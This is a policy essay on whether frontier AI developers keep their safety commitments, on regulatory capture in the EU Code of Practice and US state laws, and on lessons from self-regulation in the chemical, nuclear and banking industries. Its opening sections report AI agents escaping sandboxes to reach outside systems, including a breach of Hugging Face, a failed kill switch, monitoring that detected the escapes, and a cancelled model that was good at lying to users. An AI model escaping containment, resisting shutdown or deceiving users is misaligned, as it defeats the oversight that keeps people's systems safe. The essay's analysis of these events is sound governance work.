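The year 2026 provided more evidence than any earlier year of whether the downward or the upward forces on companies' behaviour are stronger. Much of it came from containment failures. AI companies test agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems. Fladgate reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed in September that models had escaped sandboxes, in some cases reaching live systems. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable.

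These events don't all count against the companies in the same way. A company can break a promise, fail in a way that no promise covered, or keep a promise even though doing so hurts it.

| Event | Relevant commitment | Best classification |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Seoul signatories still had no published framework in November 2025 | Publish one by February 2025 | Breach |
| xAI revised its framework in June 2026 and, by Zhu's count, gave no account of 44 material changes | SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification for material modifications | Possible breach of the law |
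| Test agents reached outside systems at several companies | Mostly safeguards for released models | Failures that the commitments largely did not cover |
| An automated kill switch failed at OpenAI on 20 September | The Paris Call's promise on shutdown came seven weeks later | Failure before the commitment existed |
| Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release | At Seoul, only to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Departure from past practice |
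| OpenAI paused some training in August | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Costly compliance, at least in part |
| OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Sufficient safeguards before release | Costly compliance, by OpenAI's account |

Of the cases in the table, xAI's comes closest to a legal violation, but Zhu does not accuse the company of one. SB 53 does not define a material modification, and xAI may have a justification that Zhu did not find or did not count.

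The agents' escapes did the most harm to outsiders, but it is hard to show that they broke a commitment. If a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards before release to outsiders, but not before "internal deployment or further development". The security rules apply earlier, but they are meant mainly to stop people from stealing or altering the model, not to protect other people's computers from it.

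OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, because it requires adequate safeguards during development only for Critical models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the model that breached Hugging Face in July was unreleased and was not Astra, which OpenAI later rated Critical. Unless the model behind the breach was also Critical, the rule on development did not apply to it. The framework listed the ability to act for long periods without human direction only as a subject for research. OpenAI may still have violated the framework, because it also covers some agents that the company uses only internally, and outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI had classified this one.

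OpenAI's later measures suggest that a commitment on containment would have been practical. The company now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. When it replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test, since OpenAI built the system with that incident in mind. There has also been at least one live test, in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

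Detection did not always lead to a quick shutdown. When the kill switch failed on 20 September, the model kept running for over two hours until engineers shut it down by hand. This may have been the same incident, in which case the shutdown failed even though the monitoring worked.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from governments is awkward for a company that asks for more outside scrutiny of the industry. Fladgate calls the decision a first for a major model. Most leading developers, including Anthropic, had given governments this kind of access for about two years, but the access was voluntary. A company can end it at any time, which makes it a poor basis for an international minimum.

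### How costly was the compliance?

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that a developer will accept losses for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and the early findings about Astra as the two reasons for urgency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If a training run needs 20% more computing, the same computers can do about 17% less training, which is a serious loss for a company that competes on the speed of its research.

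OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model was good at lying to users, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". In November OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow its releases.

How much this proves depends on why OpenAI did it. The framework's rule on Critical models explains part of its conduct. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it was still rewriting it in August, two weeks before it labelled Astra Critical. So the company was working out some of the rules as it applied them. It was also acting after a public failure, with politicians and reporters watching. A company might not hold back a model without that pressure.

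OpenAI also gave up only a limited amount by cancelling GPT-6.1. The model was an update, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so its customers still had a very capable model. OpenAI has not published the standard that the update failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how demanding it was or how far short the update fell.

Competitive pressure was also weaker than it might have been, because the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a slower pace that month and several of their companies were dealing with escapes of their own. The case shows that at least one leading developer will sometimes make sacrifices to meet its own standard, but not that it would do so while losing customers to a careless rival.

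The leading developers keep their commitments better than the most cynical observers would predict. They publish more than other companies, and at least one has withheld a product. But the promises they most visibly keep are the easy ones, and the worst failures of 2026 mostly occurred in areas where they had promised little. Their record is good enough to build on, but it is so uneven that outside checks are still needed.

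The current arrangements fail on stability. Suppose a competitor released a model next month that was as capable as the best ones but had hardly any safeguards. OpenAI could lower its requirements if it met its three conditions, Google DeepMind could count its own release as adding little risk, and Anthropic, without a clear lead, would have no duty to delay. Each company could relax its precautions without breaking its own framework, though all three might still keep them to protect their reputations or because their staff insisted.

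## What are the risks of letting companies write the rules that governments adopt?

A law could stop a careless developer from dragging down the careful ones if it set strict enough requirements for all of them. But legislators in California and officials in Brussels based their rules partly on the companies' own documents, and companies prefer rules they can easily meet. Critics call this danger regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense.

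Letting companies write the rules could harm the public in at least five ways. Laws may require only what companies already do, or leave out harms that companies would rather not discuss. The evidence for these two risks is fairly good. It is weaker for the other three: laws may keep small competitors out of the market, arrive late because the industry seems to be handling the problem, or lock in an early threshold that research soon makes outdated.

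### Why companies should have a hand in it

Officials can't write a sensible rule about a model's abilities without knowing how to measure them, and many of the people with that knowledge work for developers. In a policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more, and that only people close to the technology may be able to anticipate some of its risks.

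Companies have also found out which ideas work. Anthropic found that quick tests of biological knowledge stopped being useful, so a legislature that had required them in 2023 would have been left with an outdated law. A company can replace such a test in weeks, while a parliament might take years.

Companies are less reliable when they say what they can't do. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) recall in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that Google once claimed it could not handle requests under Europe's right to be forgotten, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year in response to them. Carmakers have likewise protested that new emission targets went too far, but met them shortly afterwards.

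Measuring a danger is also different from deciding how much of it to accept. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, records both a proposal to turn companies' best practices into global standards and the view that industry alone should not define what is "acceptable and safe". These positions are compatible. A virologist at a developer may know better than anyone how to test a model's ability to help with a pathogen, but that gives her no special authority to decide how much help the public should tolerate.

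### Anchoring

A legislator who starts from a published safety framework has to defend only the clauses that are stricter than it, because companies have already accepted the rest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how the industry influences American AI policy. A former congressional staffer told them that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because they would avoid further spending while their competitors had to catch up. Another expert thought that an apparent industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to one. Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work is to produce such a consensus.

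Companies may also weaken their voluntary standards before a law makes them binding. The EU decided to make its voluntary code on disinformation binding. As the change approached, Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok considerably scaled back their commitments, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. Commitments are easier to make when nobody can enforce them, so a government that announces it will soon adopt industry practice gives companies a reason to weaken that practice first.

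If anchoring were the whole story, the new AI laws would contain nothing that companies weren't already doing. In fact they added several duties.

| Duty | What leading developers did already | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Published some incidents by choice; shared some information inside the Forum | California requires a report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents |
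| Whistleblower protection | Some had internal channels, such as Anthropic's for anonymous reports | California forbids retaliation against certain employees and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel |
| Fines | None | Financial penalties in the EU and all three states |
| Outside audit | Commissioned reviews when they chose to | Illinois requires a yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |

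Legislators have also passed over several things that leading developers do or have promised:

- All six Forum members have a threshold for models that help non-experts with biological weapons. The state laws require developers to describe their thresholds but don't set one.
- Several developers have promised to stop development if they can't make a model safe enough. The voluntary EU Code contains a version of this promise. No American state requires it, and New York removed a similar prohibition on deployment from its own law.
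- Some developers test a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. The state laws don't demand this test.
- Leading developers have often let government institutes examine models before release. The state laws leave that voluntary too.

The laws went beyond company practice on reporting, supervision and punishment, but fell short of the best companies in defining what makes a model too dangerous to release. The additions are valuable, but they are weak evidence that legislators avoided anchoring on company practice, because any worthwhile statute would have included penalties, which companies cannot impose on themselves. Stronger evidence would be legal requirements for precautions against catastrophe that no leading developer had already adopted, and the three American states introduced hardly any.

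Anchoring is one possible explanation, but legislators may instead have reasonably doubted that the science could support a fixed threshold. They had also seen California's governor veto a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which stayed much closer to what companies were doing. If the real alternative was no law, Californians benefited from the anchored one, because even a modest legal minimum applies to the developers who had promised least. The harm comes later, if legislators treat the first law as having settled the matter.

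### Omission

Safety frameworks concentrate on rare catastrophes, such as a pathogen or an attack on the power grid. They give less attention to the harms of ordinary use, although ordinary use is what developers sell. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI safety overlooks two such harms, addiction and the loss of skills people no longer practise, when corporate initiatives and technical research set its priorities. A law that copied the Forum's three risk areas would leave out both, along with discrimination and most invasions of privacy.

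The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice shows how a harm can drop off a list. The independent experts who chaired its working groups began work in September 2024 and published three drafts before the final version in July 2025.

#### Who had access

The process was, at least formally, unusually open. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission said its AI Office guaranteed all participants access to information and a chance to "contribute meaningfully".

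*Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes a less equal process. The chairs held dedicated workshops for model providers, which about 350 other organisations couldn't attend. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Insiders told the two groups that participants never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In the larger meetings, attendees couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

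Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but developers also met the chairs in small workshops, where a seat gave them much more influence than one in a plenary of several hundred people, most of them muted. There was good reason to hold the workshops, because the chairs needed to know whether a measure was workable, but withholding the minutes is harder to justify.

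Access narrowed further at the end. Nemitz and Oueslati reported in June 2025 that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Both knew the process well, since Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission and Oueslati worked on the Act's implementation at a think tank. They were also arguing for a strict Code.

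Companies also had more resources than civil society groups, many of which had only one or two people to follow everything. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, although the Code was only one of their targets.

#### What happened to discrimination

The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, required developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which included "large-scale, illegal discrimination". It also had a weaker list of additional risks for them to consider. In confidential lobby papers, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved to the weaker list. The third draft, from March 2025, moved it, so developers had to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.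 The final Code requires every signatory to address four risks, and discrimination isn't one of them.

Rights groups objected at once. CAIDP, an American policy group with members in three of the four working groups, warned that the draft had made it optional for developers to assess discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democratic processes. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they had focused mainly on streamlining, clarifying, adding essential detail and simplifying. That description understates a change that relieved developers of a duty.

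There was, however, a respectable legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, whereas even quite simple software can discriminate. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticised this reading as too narrow. One of the Act's recitals acknowledges international approaches that name harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as risks, and the most capable models can multiply these harms because so many applications depend on them. Both readings are tenable, and the chairs adopted the narrower one, which the companies wanted.

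A harm left out of the Code can still be illegal. European equality law applies to an employer who uses a biased model, and the AI Act has separate rules for systems that rank job applicants. A short list of harms can also keep a safety team's attention on dangers that nobody else is watching. But these other laws mostly bind the firms that use a model, and those firms often can't inspect its training data or change how it works. If the developer doesn't look for the bias, an employer may discover it only after rejecting many people.

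#### What happened to external assessment

The evidence on outside testing is less clear, because two critics of the Code's third draft disagreed about whether it had weakened the requirements. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, said that it had, by letting companies avoid external assessment if they had enough in-house expertise or if their model was "similarly safe" to another. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from external assessment, although it thought that the Code as a whole had become considerably weaker since the first draft and that whistleblower protections seemed to have been reduced.

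They could both be right, since an exemption can be narrowed and still be too broad. The final Code requires independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Industry lobbyists had wanted external testing to be plainly voluntary, arguing that the Act permits internal testing, but they didn't succeed. Even with its exemptions, the Code requires more outside testing than most company frameworks do.

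#### How much the companies won

The companies objected to the Code. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The American government supported the companies, and *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code.

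Companies lost on some points. The final Code makes harmful manipulation a risk that signatories must assess, although only two of the twelve company frameworks in METR's comparison cover it. Companies also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Commission refused at the time.

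The companies may have cared more about copyright than about safety. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the resistance on external evaluation was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. In the third draft, a copyright requirement for due diligence on other people's datasets became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Developers had good reason to fight hardest over copyright, since it determines what they pay for training data. This is mildly reassuring about the safety chapter, but it reflects poorly on the drafting process.

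The companies' main leverage was the threat not to sign the Code. Meta announced in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it would stay out, and it later refused to sign even the weakened version. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials had come to measure the Code's success by the number of large companies that signed it, which made every refusal damaging to the Commission. But the Commission needed signatures less than it seemed to think, because the Act bound the companies anyway and the Commission could have adopted a stricter Code without them.

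### Entry barriers

In economists' classic account of regulatory capture, rules are too strict because established firms support costly regulation that they can afford and newcomers can't. If audits, reports and lawyers cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue pays 0.05% of it, while a company with $500 million pays 2%.

The evidence that frontier developers have used AI rules in this way is weak. Only three of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of them, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the price of computing already keeps newcomers out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator but concedes that technology companies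 have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though it says large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. The German lobby paper and Meta's complaints also suggest that some companies want fewer rules instead.

The American laws deal with most of the problem by applying their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The drawback is that a small company's model can be just as dangerous. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025) raised this objection in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* when the European drafters proposed to take a developer's size into account.

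Weak rules can hurt small firms too. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticised the third draft of the Code for reducing transparency requirements in ways that worried smaller actors. A start-up that builds on another company's model depends on what that company discloses about it. Entry barriers could still become a serious problem if governments required every developer to get a licence, or to join a body that its rivals control. The competition authorities have already raised that second concern.

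### Displacement

A voluntary programme can weaken the demand for a compulsory one. The best evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary programmes, then measured how much regulation they wanted. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, even the activists and officials, who might have been expected to be more sceptical.

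The effect appeared only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. This is a problem for anyone who wants an international minimum, because the wide coverage that makes a voluntary standard useful also makes a law look unnecessary. The Seoul Commitments, with signatories on three continents, should reduce the demand for legislation more than a promise by two companies would, even though each signatory promised very little. But the experiments concerned the environment, and people may react differently to a technology they find strange or frightening.

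*Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a theoretical model in which self-regulation saves the government some administrative costs but also delays regulation. The public is better off if companies adopt tomorrow a rule that a regulator would have needed two years to write, but probably not if they adopt half the rule and the government then waits five years to act.

In AI, displacement may take the form of companies cooperating on voluntary measures while resisting compulsory ones. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements on research and testing with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, while large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, which AI Now regards as a narrow bill. The contrast suggests this pattern, but "large parts of the industry" included many investors and companies that had signed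 no such agreement. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue more broadly that companies' safety techniques and evaluation frameworks also serve as a means of legal influence. Such techniques can still make models safer.

So far, voluntary frameworks have not prevented legislation on frontier AI, and those that California's legislature cited in its findings may have hastened it. A company's announcement can also alert people to a danger they hadn't thought about. Federal bills that would block state laws are the more immediate threat. A weak national standard modelled on industry practice would displace a great deal of state law if it barred states from going further.

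### Rigidity

Company documents are too easy to change, but statutes are too hard to change. If legislators copy an early threshold into law, it may stay there after the people who proposed it no longer support it.

The computing threshold in the American state laws comes from an executive order that is no longer in force. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California wrote the same number into SB 53 that September, and New York and Illinois used it too. It was a sensible figure for picking out the largest models of the time, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount they need halves every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 could be matched in 2028 by one that used an eighth as many, or 1.25 ×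 10^25. That is well below the American threshold, though still just above the European one.

Officials chose this number, so companies aren't solely to blame for it, but industry lobbyists have tried to raise such thresholds. A researcher at a European think tank, interviewed for Wei and colleagues' study, mentioned attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by raising its computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

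Legislators have ways to limit the damage. The Commission can amend the European threshold without new legislation, whereas California's legislature has to adopt the yearly recommendations on its definitions before they take effect. Some rigidity is also desirable. Bryson wanted the Code's introduction to mention the need for stable rules as well as rapid updating, because businesses and families have to plan ahead. That argument is stronger for duties than for measurements, since a requirement to report incidents could remain suitable for thirty years, while a benchmark written into law probably wouldn't last three.

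### What research can show about capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and a few firms with most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three. These conditions don't prove that capture has occurred, and researchers have tried to look more closely at whether it has.

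Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. They count a policy outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence caused it. They showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

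| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
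| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed worried about weak or absent regulation, and far fewer about the costly rules of the classic account. One, an executive at an American think tank, thought that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. The interview took place more than a year before SB 53, so this view now looks like a fairly good prediction.

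Interviews are a good way to find these channels, because dinners and private meetings leave few public records. But interviews can't establish that a channel changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and people outside the companies may overestimate what goes on inside them. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation, so they would not have agreed on which outcomes go against the public interest. Most didn't believe that American AI policy had been captured at that point, and the researchers say they aren't claiming it had.

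A larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analyzed the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited fewer sources than other commenters did in comments of the same length. One would expect the opposite if companies were capturing regulators by burying them in technical evidence. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources.

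This is evidence against one theory of capture. It is weak evidence about the others, because a company that can meet an official in private doesn't need to put its best arguments in a public comment. Companies may also rely on their own unpublished experience, which leaves no citation to count. Tran and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to public comments.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but some of its mechanisms, such as breaking existing law, have little to do with writing new rules. Journalists also report conflict more readily than quiet cooperation, so the count can't show how much capture there is, and the researchers say they did not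 try to measure that.

### Telling capture from shared expertise

Capture is hardest to judge when companies ask for a rule and get it. Google and Microsoft made the same request during the drafting of the EU Code, and the chairs granted it, but independent experts might have granted it too. Suppose that captured drafters would accept such a request 90% of the time, and that independent drafters would accept it 60% of the time because the legal argument was respectable. Someone who began with even odds that the drafters were captured should now put the chance at 60%.

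Stronger evidence would be something common under capture and rare without it. For example, the chairs' working papers might show that they believed discrimination belonged on the compulsory list and removed it to secure signatures. If such a paper would be found in 20% of captured processes and 1% of independent ones, finding it would raise the probability of capture from 60% to about 97%. A company's internal documents would be equally strong evidence if they showed that its engineers thought a safeguard was cheap and effective while its lobbyists called it impossible. Specialists with no ties to the industry could also review the same drafts without knowing who had requested which change. If they supported most of the changes, shared expertise would be the better explanation.

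Nothing of this kind has emerged about the EU Code or the American laws, so it would be premature to call either captured. On balance, companies should still have a narrower role than they do now. Anchoring and omission can occur without bad faith, because an honest developer that writes down the risks it knows and the precautions it takes will still produce a document with gaps, and a busy legislature may copy them. Companies should keep writing test methods and revising them often, but governments should decide which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and who checks, because those decisions don't depend on knowledge that only companies have.

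Experts who draft codes should also keep better records. The next group could publish the minutes of every meeting with a developer and, for each duty it removes from a draft, state who asked for the change and why it agreed.

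## What happened when other industries wrote their own standards?

Frontier AI is too new to show whether companies' own rules protect the public over decades, but older industries have longer records. American chemical companies adopted a code that had no penalties and later added outside auditors. Nuclear utilities set up their own inspectors and had strong reasons to obey them. Bank regulators let banks measure their own risks. The European Union kept the right to reject accounting rules written by a private body.

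### Chemicals: a code without penalties

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme its members had to adopt.

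The programme had six codes with over 100 management practices, from emergency planning to preventing pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

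King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. A code without penalties could still work if companies shamed the laggards or taught them better methods. But it could also attract polluters who wanted a better reputation, and let them relax once they had it. King and Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

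Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though this test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half, so members were probably improving too, but there was no sign that the programme was the reason.

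A company might also join because its pollution is unusually hard to reduce, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by predicting membership from conditions at a company's other plants. If local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, but the pressure shouldn't directly affect its plant in Louisiana. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads easily between a company's plants.

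Their early analysis covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. In some versions of the calculation, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

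The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution. The same two economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year by one method and 0.66 by another. Companies may have done more to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys their own equipment, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary codes work best where the company itself bears much of the harm, and they may work less well for AI models that strangers can misuse.

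#### What outside certification changed

From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

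This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes audits will fix a weak code, but the auditors were checking whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, not requiring it to emit less. An earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues also reports that by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so members were promising little that the law didn't already require. Some studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard on which the association modelled its certification, found that certified plants reduced pollution more than others. So audits of management systems can help, but the chemical industry's experience gives little reason to rely on them alone. ISO/IEC 42001 and the Illinois audits of AI developers have the same limitation.

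### Nuclear power: why the utilities complied

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. An INPO director recalled, in a transcript published by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, that within two months of the accident many in the industry saw that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety.

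INPO sends teams to inspect every plant and grades each one from 1, the best, to 4. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the visits took place about every 17 months. INPO aims for a higher level of performance than the law requires, but it has no legal authority over the utilities and doesn't publish its reports. Its formal powers are much weaker than those of FINRA, which regulates American brokers on the industry's behalf and can fine and expel its members, but the utilities take INPO very seriously.

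One reason is that an accident at one company's nuclear plant makes people afraid of every company's plants, so the worst operator can put the best one out of business. Executives therefore have reason to press each other to improve. A vice president at NRG Energy told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives are "really challenged by their peers" about their plants' results. Shame works better here than it did in the chemical industry because the executives see an independent inspector's grade instead of a company's account of itself.

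Operators also have a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to the rest. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO. He probably exaggerates its importance in 1979, when the most an operator could owe was $5 million per reactor. The maximum is now more than $150 million, which gives operators a much stronger reason to worry about unsafe plants elsewhere. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection costs a plant money even without an accident.

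Utilities also know that if they ignore INPO, it may go to the NRC, which can close a plant. INPO therefore rarely needs to involve the regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They quote the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

That arrangement depends on the regulator doing its own work. The NRC carried out about 6,000 inspections a year, and GAO found no evidence that it relied on INPO's evaluations instead. But there were small signs that INPO's work was replacing some of the NRC's. In 1982 the NRC reduced one type of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. Over two years it also decided about 12 times not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings, unlike the NRC's notices, are not public,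 so only the plants got the information.

Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care, because every utility joined INPO at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate. Both organizations also failed to catch a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

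#### Could another industry copy INPO?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that the offshore industry would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight, but that government could not do the whole job alone. The commission saw the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a useful model, but did not want the American Petroleum Institute to take on that role because it was also the oil industry's main lobbyist.

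The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, which puts it in a better position than the petroleum institute. But its members' policy staff hold most of the seats on its board, whereas INPO's authority comes largely from inspectors who have run plants themselves.

INPO also had an easier industry to organise. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counted only 26 American utilities with reactors, on 66 sites, and contrasted them with a much more varied oil industry. Even INPO has trouble with newcomers. Its representative said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* that INPO had communicated little with some new reactor companies, many of which were developing very small reactors.

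### Banking: when companies measure their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Riskier loans should require more capital. Basel II, an international agreement that the EU applied from 2007, let large banks estimate that risk with their own models if their supervisor approved the models. A public formula then turned each estimate into a capital requirement.

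Under the formula's standard assumptions, a bank needs about €9.2 million of capital for a €100 million company loan with a 2% yearly chance of default, and about €7.4 million if the chance is 1%. A bank that reports 1% when the true chance is 2% therefore holds a fifth less capital than it should.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual loans in Germany to compare loans under the models with loans under the older approach. They could do this because German banks moved to the new system in stages. They found that the models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual ones.

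The banks charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than their models implied. This makes honest error a less likely explanation, even though a financial crisis can make a carefully built model wrong. In the 2022 version of the study, Behn and colleagues also found that banks with more to gain from underreporting risk did more of it. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

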